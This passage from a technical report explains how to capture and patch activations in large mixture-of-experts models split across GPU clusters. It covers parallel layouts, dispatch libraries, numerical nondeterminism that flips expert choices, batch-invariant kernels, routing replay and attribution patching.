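Both layouts also use sequence parallelism within each group of four GPUs. In the larger layout, 64 of the 320 GPUs hold the shared expert and extra copies of heavily used experts. With one expert per GPU, each GPU reads only that expert's weights from memory in every MoE layer. This suits generation, where reading weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

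The sizes have since changed. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), a second-hand account, reports that by March 2025 DeepSeek generated text with 144-way expert parallelism and a full copy of the attention weights on every GPU. Outside DeepSeek, SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a similar system on 12 nodes of eight H100s. The system processed 52,300 prompt tokens and generated 22,300 tokens per second per node.

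These layouts make capture harder because activations for the prompt and the response come from different machines. Both need hooks, and the results have to be joined by request. In the 320-GPU layout, a request's residual stream is on four GPUs, split by token between blocks, while its eight routed expert outputs in each layer are on eight other GPUs, possibly on eight nodes. DeepSeek also updates its extra expert copies periodically, for example every ten minutes, so a hook on one expert may need to move during a long experiment. An experiment that forces many tokens to the same expert would overload the GPU that holds it.

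Capture is simpler with pipeline parallelism between nodes and all other splitting inside them. On four Frontier nodes, each node could hold about 15 MoE layers, with 16 heads and 32 experts per layer on each GPU. All of a layer's activations would then be on one node, and only the residual stream would cross Slingshot. The main drawback is that vLLM's recording of expert choices may not work with pipeline parallelism.

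An even simpler layout gives each GPU its own pipeline stage. A Frontier GPU can hold two MoE layers (46 GB), so DeepSeek-V3 would need 29 stages, which fit on the same four nodes. As with Hugging Face's option of placing whole layers on separate GPUs, every hook would have access to complete activations. Processing a few hundred prompts at once could keep most of the 29 GPUs busy. Both capture layouts are inferred from memory sizes, so a team should test them on a few prompts before planning a large run.

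### What fast dispatch libraries expect

DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for dispatch and combine, is fast because it bypasses the CPU. In ordinary network software, the CPU sends commands to the network card after the GPU finishes a computation. In DeepEP, GPU threads write these commands directly to the network card as soon as the router has chosen the experts, and they can send each token without waiting for the others.

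Mao and colleagues explain that this method ties the software to particular hardware, because the GPU has to know the layout of the network card's control registers, which differs between manufacturers and is often proprietary. The method also assumes that messages arrive in a certain order. The sender writes a token's data into the receiver's memory, then increases a counter to signal that it is there. If the network delivers the counter update first, the receiving expert may process old data left in the buffer. For a researcher, that would be worse than a crash, because the capture would contain plausible vectors from the wrong token.

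The official DeepEP supported only NVIDIA GPUs and network cards when Mao and colleagues wrote their paper. Its high-throughput mode also required eight GPUs joined by NVLink, so that mode couldn't run on their nodes, which each had one GH200, a chip that combines an NVIDIA CPU and GPU.

UEP, Mao and colleagues' system, returns a small part of the work to the CPU. The GPU puts a 16-byte command in a queue, and a CPU thread reads it and instructs the network card. The token's data still goes directly from GPU to GPU. If a counter update arrives too early, a CPU thread on the receiving side holds it until the data arrives. Going through the CPU adds 3–5 microseconds to an operation that takes about 200 microseconds for small batches. For large batches on NVIDIA hardware, UEP's dispatch time was within 5% of DeepEP's. UEP also ran on AMD's MI300X with network cards from NVIDIA and Broadcom.

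Using UEP on Frontier would take more work. UEP needs a standard programming interface for the network card, ideally libibverbs, while published training software for Frontier reaches Slingshot through a different interface, libfabric. UEP also uses up to four CPU threads per GPU, each pinned to its own core. On a Frontier node, that would take up to 32 of the 56 cores normally available to users, and some capture tools also need CPU threads.

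### Support for Slingshot, AMD and Intel

*NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026) compares seven dispatch libraries. One is built for AMD GPUs, and another is described as portable across manufacturers. The comparison doesn't list Slingshot among the network types or Intel GPUs among the targets. Goldman and colleagues' own library uses NVIDIA's standard communication software, NCCL, which accepts plug-ins for other networks, but they tested it on H100s.

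Recent AMD GPUs have several software options for expert parallelism. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* benchmarks DeepSeek models with large-scale expert parallelism on every AMD data-centre GPU sold in Western markets and released in the previous three years. SGLang's *Expert Parallelism* lists MORI, the AMD library in Goldman and colleagues' comparison, among its dispatch methods. Frontier's MI250X is older than the benchmarked GPUs, and AMD's port of DeepEP may not run on it. The port requires an MI300X or MI308X, although support for more GPUs is planned.

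There is less evidence about Aurora. Its GPUs can send data to the network cards without first copying it to CPU memory, which is one of the features fast dispatch needs. But someone would have to translate the GPU code. Mao and colleagues needed three person-months to add support for AMD GPUs and Amazon's network cards, which gives a rough idea of the effort.

General-purpose communication is the fallback on both machines. vLLM's default dispatch method uses an all-gather and a reduce-scatter, and doesn't need GPU threads that control network cards. Over four nodes connected in a ring, the method moves about 6.4 MB per token at two bytes per number, less than twice the 3.7 MB for one copy per node. On 40 nodes it would move about 64 MB. A small capture run can therefore work without a fast dispatch library, but a large service could not.

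The engine also has to use the fast network. For InfiniBand, the usual network in NVIDIA clusters, vLLM's documentation recommends turning on detailed communication logs to check which transport is in use. A line ending in `NET/Socket` means the data is going through ordinary network sockets, which are too slow for tensor parallelism between nodes. On a Slingshot machine, the same line would probably mean the libfabric plug-in hasn't loaded.

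### Measurements on Slingshot machines

The best evidence about mixture-of-experts models on Slingshot comes from training. In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained a 545-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of Frontier's GPUs. The model had the same width, number of layers and expert counts as DeepSeek-V3, but slightly larger experts. For communication, they used RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, with a plug-in that connects it to libfabric.

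In training on Frontier with 256 experts and eight chosen per token, up to 75.1% of the copies sent in dispatch were unnecessary, because another copy of the same token was going to the same node. Random routing would produce almost exactly this rate on two nodes, where eight copies go to two destinations. On four nodes the measured rate was 54.8%, also close to what random routing would produce. Sending one copy per node cut the time for communication between nodes by 52.5% and made the whole dispatch step 1.55 times as fast.

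Yuan and colleagues found that the network became unpredictable beyond 256 GPUs, with delays more than ten times the average in the exchange of tokens. They attribute these delays to traffic between racks and to other users' jobs. The 1,024-GPU run reached 10.44 petaflops in total, about 5% of the GPUs' peak speed. Four nodes have only 32 GPUs, but DeepSeek's 320-GPU layout would exceed the 256-GPU threshold.

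Training speed is weak evidence about activation capture. *X-MoE* doesn't test inference, hooks or CUDA graphs, and it checks correctness by comparing training loss on a 10-billion-parameter model with that of another system. The two loss curves were close but didn't match exactly, because the systems used different rules for dropping tokens. A patching experiment needs a much stricter comparison.

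The vLLM-Lens benchmark is more direct evidence. Its developers ran it on Isambard in the UK, whose GPU machine, Isambard-AI, also uses Slingshot. They don't mention the network, but their runs on four and five nodes very probably used it. If so, capturing the residual stream of DeepSeek V3.2 works over Slingshot. But Isambard-AI has NVIDIA GPUs, so the benchmark doesn't test capture on AMD or Intel GPUs. It also doesn't test dispatch over Slingshot, because each pipeline stage had four tensor-parallel ranks, matching the four GPUs in a node, and only pipeline traffic had to cross the network.

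The speed of a capture on Frontier can only be estimated from the hardware. Each GPU can send 36 GB/s to the CPU, which is more than enough for the residual stream, but each node's local solid-state drives write at only 2 GB/s. Four nodes could together save 8 GB/s, enough for the residual stream at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 for about 9,000 tokens a second. The drives hold 3.84 TB per node, so four nodes could store about 17 million tokens. Users have to copy the data themselves to the shared file system, where the facility deletes files older than 90 days.

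## Numerical differences that change which experts run

Two runs of the same prompt on the same model often produce slightly different activations. In a dense model, a tiny difference in one layer usually causes a tiny difference in the next, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can also make the router select a different expert, which changes the layer's output abruptly. A researcher comparing an edited run with an unedited one therefore needs to know how much two unedited runs differ.

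### Why the order of addition matters

Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 256. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

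GPU programs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

Tensor parallelism changes the order of addition. If one rank holds 256, 1 and 1 and adds them from left to right, it gets 256. If rank 0 holds 256 and rank 1 holds the two ones, rank 1 first computes 2, and the all-reduce gives 258. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that this affects only matrices split by rows, such as $W^O$, because splitting by columns keeps each sum whole on one rank. Pipeline parallelism moves whole layers, so it doesn't change any sums. Going from eight to 16 tensor-parallel ranks can therefore change Llama 3.1 405B's activations, while adding a second pipeline stage of eight ranks should not.

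Expert parallelism can have a similar effect. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example with eight ranks, experts 5 and 17 share a rank, which may add their outputs together before sending them back. With 16 ranks, the two experts are on different ranks, so their outputs may be added in a different order.

Batch size matters because GPU programs divide their work according to how much there is. With many tokens in the batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum for its own outputs. With few tokens, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum over several cores and then adds the pieces. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence on batch size, rather than random timing inside the GPU, as the usual cause of varying output. A thousand repeats of one matrix multiplication gave identical bits, but the first row of a large batch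 came out differently when the GPU computed it alone. On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests.

Changing the batch size does not always change the output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes in vLLM that gave identical outputs during generation, though these groups became rarer as the text got longer.

Engines also choose between several kernels for the same operation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found no way to predict from the source code which kernels agree. Two versions of an attention kernel gave different results for 31 of 32 output probabilities, while 18 settings of an expert kernel agreed bit for bit. They also note that an engine groups attention sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and generates 50 than when it reads all 150 as a prompt. This matters because interpretability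 researchers often generate a response and later run the finished text through the model again to capture activations.

### When a choice flips

Let $t_8$ and $t_9$ be the eighth- and ninth-highest totals of score and bias for a token, and let $\gamma = t_8 - t_9$ be the gap between them. In a second run, rounding changes the totals by $\varepsilon_8$ and $\varepsilon_9$. The new difference is

$$(t_8 + \varepsilon_8) - (t_9 + \varepsilon_9) = \gamma - (\varepsilon_9 - \varepsilon_8)$$

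so the ninth expert overtakes the eighth when $\varepsilon_9 - \varepsilon_8 > \gamma$. Suppose the totals are 0.6120 and 0.6115. If the first falls by 0.0003 and the second rises by 0.0003, the error in their difference is 0.0006, which exceeds the gap of 0.0005, and the choice flips. If both rise by 0.01, nothing changes. *ReMoE* (2026) proves a related condition for the whole set of experts: it can't change if every expert's error is smaller than half the gap.

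Researchers who want to measure these gaps should record router scores in 32 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so both totals in the example would round to the same value.

DeepSeek-V3's group rule adds a second way for small numerical differences to change which experts run. The router keeps the four groups of experts with the highest summed scores, so a small difference can swap the fourth and fifth groups when they are nearly tied. If the fourth group drops out, the token loses all its chosen experts in that group.

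When rounding error swaps the 8th- and 9th-ranked experts and their gates are similar, the layer's output changes by about $g\,(E_9(u) - E_8(u))$. A smaller rounding error doesn't make this change smaller. DeepSeek-V3's eight gates add up to 2.5, so the average gate is about 0.31, and replacing one expert can noticeably change the residual stream.

Small risks also add up over the layers. If each of the 58 MoE layers flips with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, the share of tokens with at least one flip is

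$$1 - 0.999^{58} = 5.6\%$$

or about 225 tokens in a 4,000-token prompt. Real flips aren't independent, because a flip at one layer changes the input to every later router, and later tokens attend to the affected token.

### Measured flip rates

The best-known measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses. An inference engine generates the responses, and a separate training engine recomputes their probabilities to update the weights. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated responses to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same text through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two engines. For 94% of tokens, the engines selected a different expert in at least one layer,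 and the average token had differences in about six layers.

The model has 48 layers, so if flips were independent, a rate of 10% per layer would affect more than 99% of tokens. The measured 94% suggests that flips cluster in some tokens.

The two engines' output probabilities also differed more than they did for a dense model. The KL divergence between them, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. In one training run, the mismatch grew until the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for a tenth of the tokens, and training collapsed at step 60.

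These rates compare SGLang with Megatron, which are separate programs with different kernels, so they are probably too high for two runs in the same engine. They are more relevant to a researcher who generates text in vLLM and captures activations in another library.

*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) gives evidence about the cause from small models trained many times with the same data and starting weights but different parallel layouts. After 16 training steps, changing the layout had altered only 0.06–0.10% of routing decisions, close to the 0.1% in the example above. Early in training, almost all the flipped decisions were near-ties. At step 8, a random flipped decision had a smaller gap between competing experts' scores than a random unchanged one 97–100% of the time.

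Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions in models with eight experts and 23% in models with 64. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, so near-ties may be even more common in it. But Xin's models had at most 117 million parameters, and small differences in their weights accumulated during training, which doesn't happen in inference.

Evidence from inference engines mostly concerns generated text. Thinking Machines Lab gave the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began giving a birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City".

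Xin and colleagues found that changing the load on SGLang altered Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and its final answer on 33. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94%, so a benchmark average would have hidden the differences. A patching experiment compares individual runs, so the differences would not average out.

Text can also change without any expert flipping, because a dense model can have near-ties between words at its last step. In the same tests, the text from the dense Llama 3.1 70B changed on 484 problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive to batching as its dense controls, but it didn't record which experts ran, so routing may not have been the cause. None of these studies counted flips between two runs of a large model in one engine under different loads. vLLM can now return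 the chosen experts, so a team can count flips on its own system.

For such a count, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends comparing the whole set of chosen experts instead of only the highest-scoring one. The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one of DeepSeek-V3's eight chosen experts changes, seven are in both sets and nine are in at least one, so the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78.

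### Hooks that change the output

Even a hook that only reads can alter the numbers, as Yu and colleagues found for queries and keys. Their tests of DMI-Lib on the dense model Qwen3-0.6B compared outputs with and without a hook at each point:

| Captured values | Output at 16 bits | Output at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream and its normalised copies | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
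| Values, head outputs and attention output | Identical | Identical |
| Feed-forward input, neurons and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and word scores | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | Not available | Not available |

When the compiler merges two operations, the value passed between them can stay at 32 bits. A hook between them forces the GPU to write that value to memory in the model's 16-bit format, which rounds it. Qwen3 normalises and rotates its queries and keys, so the hooks probably separated these steps.

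The table is reassuring for experiments on the residual stream, but a mixture-of-experts model could behave differently. The router in each layer can amplify a rounding difference, and the compiler may merge different operations. A hook that requires eager execution can cause larger differences because turning off compilation changes many kernels at once.

### Identical results at any batch size

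A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds the numbers for each token in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this for matrix multiplication by using one kernel setting for all batch sizes. For attention, which splits its sum over earlier tokens into pieces, it fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 tokens then always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 under one load and two of 500 under another. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses from Qwen3-235B-A22B were identical. In a speed test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

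Inference engines soon adopted the method. SGLang at first supported it only for dense models on one or two tensor-parallel ranks, with an average slowdown of 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM users can now turn on batch invariance with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta, but its developers have tested it on DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama 3.1 series. It requires NVIDIA GPUs, so it can't run on Frontier or Aurora.

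The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Xin and colleagues measured 1.6–6.3 times the normal time per generated token for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8–10.3 times for vLLM's, although the largest figures came from servers with growing queues. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04–1.17 times the normal time. It keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes the few values that would let the batch affect which kernel is chosen. Its results match only within one layout, and the largest model tested was Llama 3.1 70B. For a few hundred prompts, even a threefold slowdown is usually acceptable, so vLLM's built-in mode is the simpler choice where it works.

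Some newer models need less correction. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for V4's training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as minimal. The kernels help only if the researcher's engine uses them.

### Identical results at any tensor-parallel size

Batch-invariant kernels don't make eight ranks agree with 16. Zhang, Ding and colleagues solve this by adding numbers in a fixed binary tree. With eight pieces, the order is always

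$$\big((p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4)\big) + \big((p_5 + p_6) + (p_7 + p_8)\big)$$

One rank can compute the whole tree, two ranks can each compute half, and four can each compute one pair. The ranks then complete the remaining additions in the same order.

The paper tested Qwen3-8B on each problem under 12 combinations of batch size and tensor-parallel size. On a set of competition questions, ordinary kernels gave 12 different outputs per problem, batch-invariant kernels gave 7.9 on average, and the tree gave one. The tree increased response time by 22–63% compared with ordinary inference. The experiments covered only dense models with up to 32 billion parameters and at most eight ranks, so they don't show that the method works for expert parallelism.

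An option with less overhead is to keep the tensor-parallel size the same in every run and change only the number of pipeline stages. The GPU type should also stay the same, since different GPUs can use different instructions for the same multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that avoid this by making the order of addition depend only on the shape of the matrices.

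### Replaying recorded expert choices

Routing replay leaves small numerical differences in place but prevents them from changing which experts run. The first run records the chosen set $C$ for every token and layer. The second run uses that set but computes the gates from its own scores. Ma and colleagues replayed SGLang's expert choices in the training engine. The KL divergence between the two engines halved to 0.00075, close to that of the dense model, which suggests that flips caused about half of the original mismatch. A training setup that had collapsed at step 60 ran for all 180 steps with replay. Replay made each training step about 3% slower.

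Other developers have adopted replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable.

The *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* in Hugging Face's Transformers library shows how to replace a model's router with one that accepts recorded expert choices. It also includes a one-line conversion from vLLM's array of expert numbers, so a researcher can generate text in vLLM, then study it with ordinary PyTorch hooks while the same experts run. Replay needs a complete record of expert numbers, which may require turning off prefix caching.

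Replay is less suitable as a default for edited runs because it also prevents the edit from changing which experts run. It can still leave numerical differences in the activations, which batch-invariant kernels eliminate as long as the layout and software stay the same.

### Repeating the unedited run

Whichever remedy a team uses, it can measure the remaining noise by running the unedited prompt several times:

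1. Run the prompt alone twice with the same settings and compare the results bit by bit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls this an identity control and found no changed tokens in any valid test. The check can fail, though. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), only 30% of positions matched until the experimenters disabled one attention kernel.
2. Add the hooks without making any edits, and compare the output with that of the run without hooks.
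3. Repeat the unedited run, perhaps 20 times, under the conditions of the real experiment. *Exact on Paper* (2026) restarts the engine and reorders the same requests to measure this kind of noise.
4. Report the spread of the result and the share of expert choices that changed.

Suppose an experiment measures the difference between two words' scores, and 20 unedited runs give a mean of 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In one patched run, a change of 0.04 can't be distinguished from noise, but a change of 0.6 can.

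With batch-invariant kernels, the spread should be zero, but the router's choice in a near-tie is still arbitrary. It makes the same choice every time, and almost any edit could reverse it. In the pretraining study, Xin changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount to see how far the effects of a meaningless change would propagate. A patching experiment can do the same by adding a tiny random vector at the location of the edit, with a different seed for each run. If these runs change the result as much as the patch does, the patch's effect is evidence only that the prompt is close to a routing boundary.

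## Activation patching across a split model

Once a team knows how much the outputs of its unedited runs differ, it can test whether copying one activation from one run into another changes the output by more than that. On a split model, the copying is mostly a matter of tracking the saved pieces, because each rank only has to put back its own. The result is harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model because a patch at one layer can also change which experts run in every later layer.

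### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The clean run uses a prompt that the model answers correctly. The corrupted run uses a version of it, altered so that the answer changes. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. The researcher compares the three runs by a number $m$, usually the difference between the model's scores for two candidate words. The recovery is

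$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $m$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, $R$ is 3/4. A patch with no effect gives 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer gives 1.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used this measure on prompts with a rule such as "dog" for numbers above 5 and "cat" otherwise. They copied the last token's residual stream between runs, one layer at a time. In one test, they took the stream from a prompt that swapped the two words but kept the condition true. Gemma-3-4B kept its answer when they patched layer 22 and changed it 99% of the time when they patched layer 23. At layer 22 the stream therefore seems to carry whether the condition is true, and at layer 23 the answer word. An off-by-one error in the layer number, which is easy to make when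 layers are numbered separately within each pipeline stage, would have reversed this finding.

Recovery is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results. If results vary by 0.05 between repeated runs, the noise in $R$ is about 0.01 when the clean and corrupted results differ by 4, but 0.25 when they differ by only 0.2.

A patch that only damages the model can also look like a recovery. Suppose $m$ is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and the patch disrupts the model so much that $m$ becomes 0. $R$ is then 0.5, although the patch transferred nothing useful. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, control for this by patching the same prompt twice, once with activations from each of two examples that have opposite labels. Damage that both patches cause cancels out of the difference between the two results.

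### The procedure on a split model

The simplest method keeps every saved activation on the rank that will need it:

1. In the clean run, a hook on each rank copies that rank's piece of the activation and keeps it in GPU memory.
2. The corrupted prompt runs in the same layout without a patch, which gives $m_{\text{corrupted}}$.
3. The corrupted prompt runs again. At the chosen layer and token, every rank that saved a piece writes it over its current one.
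4. The last pipeline stage scores the candidate words, and the researcher calculates $R$.

To patch the residual stream after layer 100 of Llama 3.1 405B on two nodes, all eight ranks of the second node save and restore the same 16,384 numbers. To patch attention head 77, one rank saves and restores 128 numbers.

The method even works for partial values. If $p_r$ is rank $r$'s term of a block output, restoring every rank's own term before the all-reduce gives

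$$\sum_r p_r^{\text{clean}} = z^{\text{clean}}$$

which is the correct clean output. The eightfold error occurs only if every rank writes the finished vector there. If one rank misses the patch, the sum mixes seven clean terms with a corrupted one, and the result belongs to neither run.

Storage is rarely a problem. At two bytes per number, the residual stream for 100 tokens takes 87 MB across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 413 MB for Llama, so the clean values for a whole sweep can stay on the GPUs. With pipeline parallelism, each rank stores only its own layers' activations, so no saved activation has to cross the network.

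Du and colleagues also replaced a run's activations with values recorded from that same run. This self-patch should leave the output unchanged, so it is an easy way to test whether the hooks restore the right pieces in the right places. It can't detect tokens matched incorrectly between two prompts, because it uses only one prompt.

Prompts are easiest to match if they have the same number of tokens and differ in only one or two of them. If a name takes two tokens in one prompt and three in the other, every later token shifts by one position. Du and colleagues needed to match passages of different lengths. For a passage of $R$ tokens that receives activations from one of $L$ tokens, they matched token $j$ (counting from 0) to token

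$$\left\lfloor \frac{j(L-1)}{R-1} + \frac{1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

of the other. With nine receiving tokens and five donor tokens, tokens 1 and 2 both receive the activation of donor token 1. The rule keeps the order and the end points, but it doesn't ensure that matched tokens play the same role. Attention keys need extra care, because a rotated key copied from token 12 to token 14 would still encode position 12.

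The patched runs can share a batch, each with a different patch, if the hooks can find each request's rows. Prefix caching has to be off, or one patched run may reuse another's keys and values.

### If the layout changes between runs

A saved file that records only a rank and a local index doesn't identify a head unless the number of ranks is also known. In Llama, local head 5 on rank 4 is head 69 when the model is split across eight ranks and head 37 when it is split across 16. Both heads have 128 output numbers, so the patch would write one head's clean output over the other's without an error.

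A layer's position within its stage also depends on how the model is split. The 37th layer on the second pipeline stage is layer 100 if Llama is split into two equal stages, and layer 79 if it is split into three. With expert parallelism, the engine's load balancer may move an expert to another rank between the two runs.

The rank that processes a token can change between the clean and corrupted runs even if no one edits a setting. With data-parallel attention, the engine may send the clean prompt to rank 2 and the corrupted one to rank 5, while the saved activation stays on rank 2. With sequence parallelism, a token's rank depends on the prompt's length. Over eight ranks, token 48 is on rank 4 if the prompt has 96 tokens and on rank 3 if it has 104.

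Saving whole tensors avoids these errors. The software gathers the pieces, labels them by layer, head or expert number, and token position, and splits them again to fit the current layout. This takes more communication, but the file works on any layout. All three runs should still use the same tensor-parallel size, or rounding differences would become part of the measured effect.

### The cost of a sweep

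Researchers usually don't know in advance which activation matters, so they try many. Every patch needs its own forward pass. For one pair of 100-token prompts, patching the residual stream of DeepSeek-V3 at every layer and position takes

$$61 \times 100 = 6{,}100$$

patched passes, plus the clean and corrupted runs. At an illustrative speed of 10,000 tokens per second, that is about a minute of work. A study with 1,000 prompt pairs would take 17 hours.

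Smaller components take longer. The model has $58 \times 256 = 14{,}848$ routed experts, but only $58 \times 8 = 464$ run on any one token. Patching an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the corrupted run changes nothing. An expert that ran in only one of them does count, so there may be up to 928 candidates per token if the two runs share no choices. The table assumes that both runs chose the same experts:

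| What to patch in DeepSeek-V3 | Patched passes | Time at 10,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer and position | 6,100 | 1 minute |
| Active routed experts, last position | 464 | 5 seconds |
| Active routed experts, every position | 46,400 | 8 minutes |
| Attention heads, every position | 780,800 | 2.2 hours |
| Neurons of active routed experts, last position | 950,272 | 2.6 hours |

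These times assume full batches. Slower hooks, or one prompt at a time, could make them many times longer.

Much of this work repeats earlier calculations. A patch can't affect earlier tokens or earlier layers, so a program that reused their saved values would do only about a quarter of the work in the residual-stream sweep. Inference engines can reuse saved values for earlier tokens, but they have no standard way to start a forward pass at a middle layer.

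### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a gradient, which measures how much $m$ changes when an activation $a$ changes slightly. The estimate for one patch is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One backward pass gives the gradients for every layer and position. Two forward passes and one backward pass can therefore replace the 6,102 forward passes of the residual-stream sweep.

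The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear. Suppose $m = a^2$, with $a = 1$ in the corrupted run and $a = 3$ in the clean run. The patch changes $m$ from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at $a = 1$ is 2 and $a$ changes by 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$, half the true effect.

Errors in practice can be as large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways the estimates can miss an important component. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, although a full patch might. Large positive and negative effects can also cancel in the gradient.

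Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch, rather than to the patched component itself. They add the next term of the approximation:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $m$. In the toy example, the extra term is 4, which brings the estimate to the correct 8. The ratio of this term to the first estimate also indicates when that estimate may be unreliable. A ratio near 1, as in this example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. Each correction takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, so Zhang and Wang apply it only where the ratio is high. A version that splits the patch into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

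Exact patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ran 256 exact patches per layer. They patched a representative sample of components and those with the largest estimates, then used the sample's median error to adjust the unmeasured estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17–26% less error than patching only the components with the largest estimates in the same time. The largest model they tested was the dense Qwen3-32B. At 256 patches per layer, DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would need 15,616 patches, more than an exact sweep of the residual stream, so the method makes sense mainly for heads and neurons.

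### Gradients on a split model

Inference engines don't support attribution patching because they are built only for forward passes. A backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, which an engine discards or overwrites once the next operation has used them. Many fused kernels have no backward version, and the engine's CUDA graphs contain only forward operations. Researchers therefore use ordinary PyTorch or a training framework. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a short nnsight program that runs attribution patching remotely on NDIF.

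The model's weights stay fixed, so the software doesn't need the weight gradients and optimiser data that take up so much memory in training. Across pipeline stages, the backward pass works as follows:

1. During the forward pass, each stage saves the residual stream at the start of each of its layers. It can recompute the other values later, one layer at a time.
2. The last stage computes $m$ and works back through its layers to the gradient at its own input.
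3. It sends this gradient, which has as many numbers as the residual stream, to the stage before it.
4. The earlier stage continues from there, and so on back to the first layer.

Each stage multiplies its gradients by its own saved activation differences, so only the estimates have to leave the GPUs. For the sweep above, that is 6,100 numbers.

Tensor parallelism adds another all-reduce in the backward pass. Each rank uses the block's input $u$ for different heads or neurons, so it computes only its own term of the gradient for $u$, and the all-reduce sums these terms. A hook that reads the gradient before this sum gets a vector with the right shape but the wrong values. After the sum, every rank has the same gradient, so adding the estimates from all eight ranks would overstate the residual stream's importance by a factor of eight. Estimates for heads aren't overcounted, because each head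 is on one rank.

Expert parallelism needs backward versions of dispatch and combine as well. Even with these, the gradient can't show what an unchosen expert would have done. For a router that applies a softmax to the chosen experts' scores, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive the gradient for expert $j$'s score $s_j$. With $m$ in place of their loss, it is

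$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = \mathbf{1}\{j \in C\}\; g_j \left(\nabla_h m \cdot (E_j(u) - h)\right)$$

where $h$ is the combined output of the chosen experts. The first factor is 1 if the expert is in the chosen set $C$ and 0 if it isn't. DeepSeek-V3 computes its gates differently, but an unchosen expert's gradient is zero there too. If the eighth-highest score is 0.52 and the ninth is 0.50, a small change to the ninth has no effect at all, while an increase of 0.03 replaces an expert. A gradient can only represent the small change.

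Experts that the gradient misses can change the output considerably. Using correct solutions to mathematics problems, Yoon and colleagues replaced the experts chosen for one token at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with each of 32 other sets of eight, recomputed the gates and finished the pass. On the 6.9% of tokens that were hardest to predict with the alternative sets, the best set raised the probability of the correct next token from 40.2% to 60.6%. Picking the best of 32 sets exaggerates the effect of a typical change.

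### Fixed and free routing

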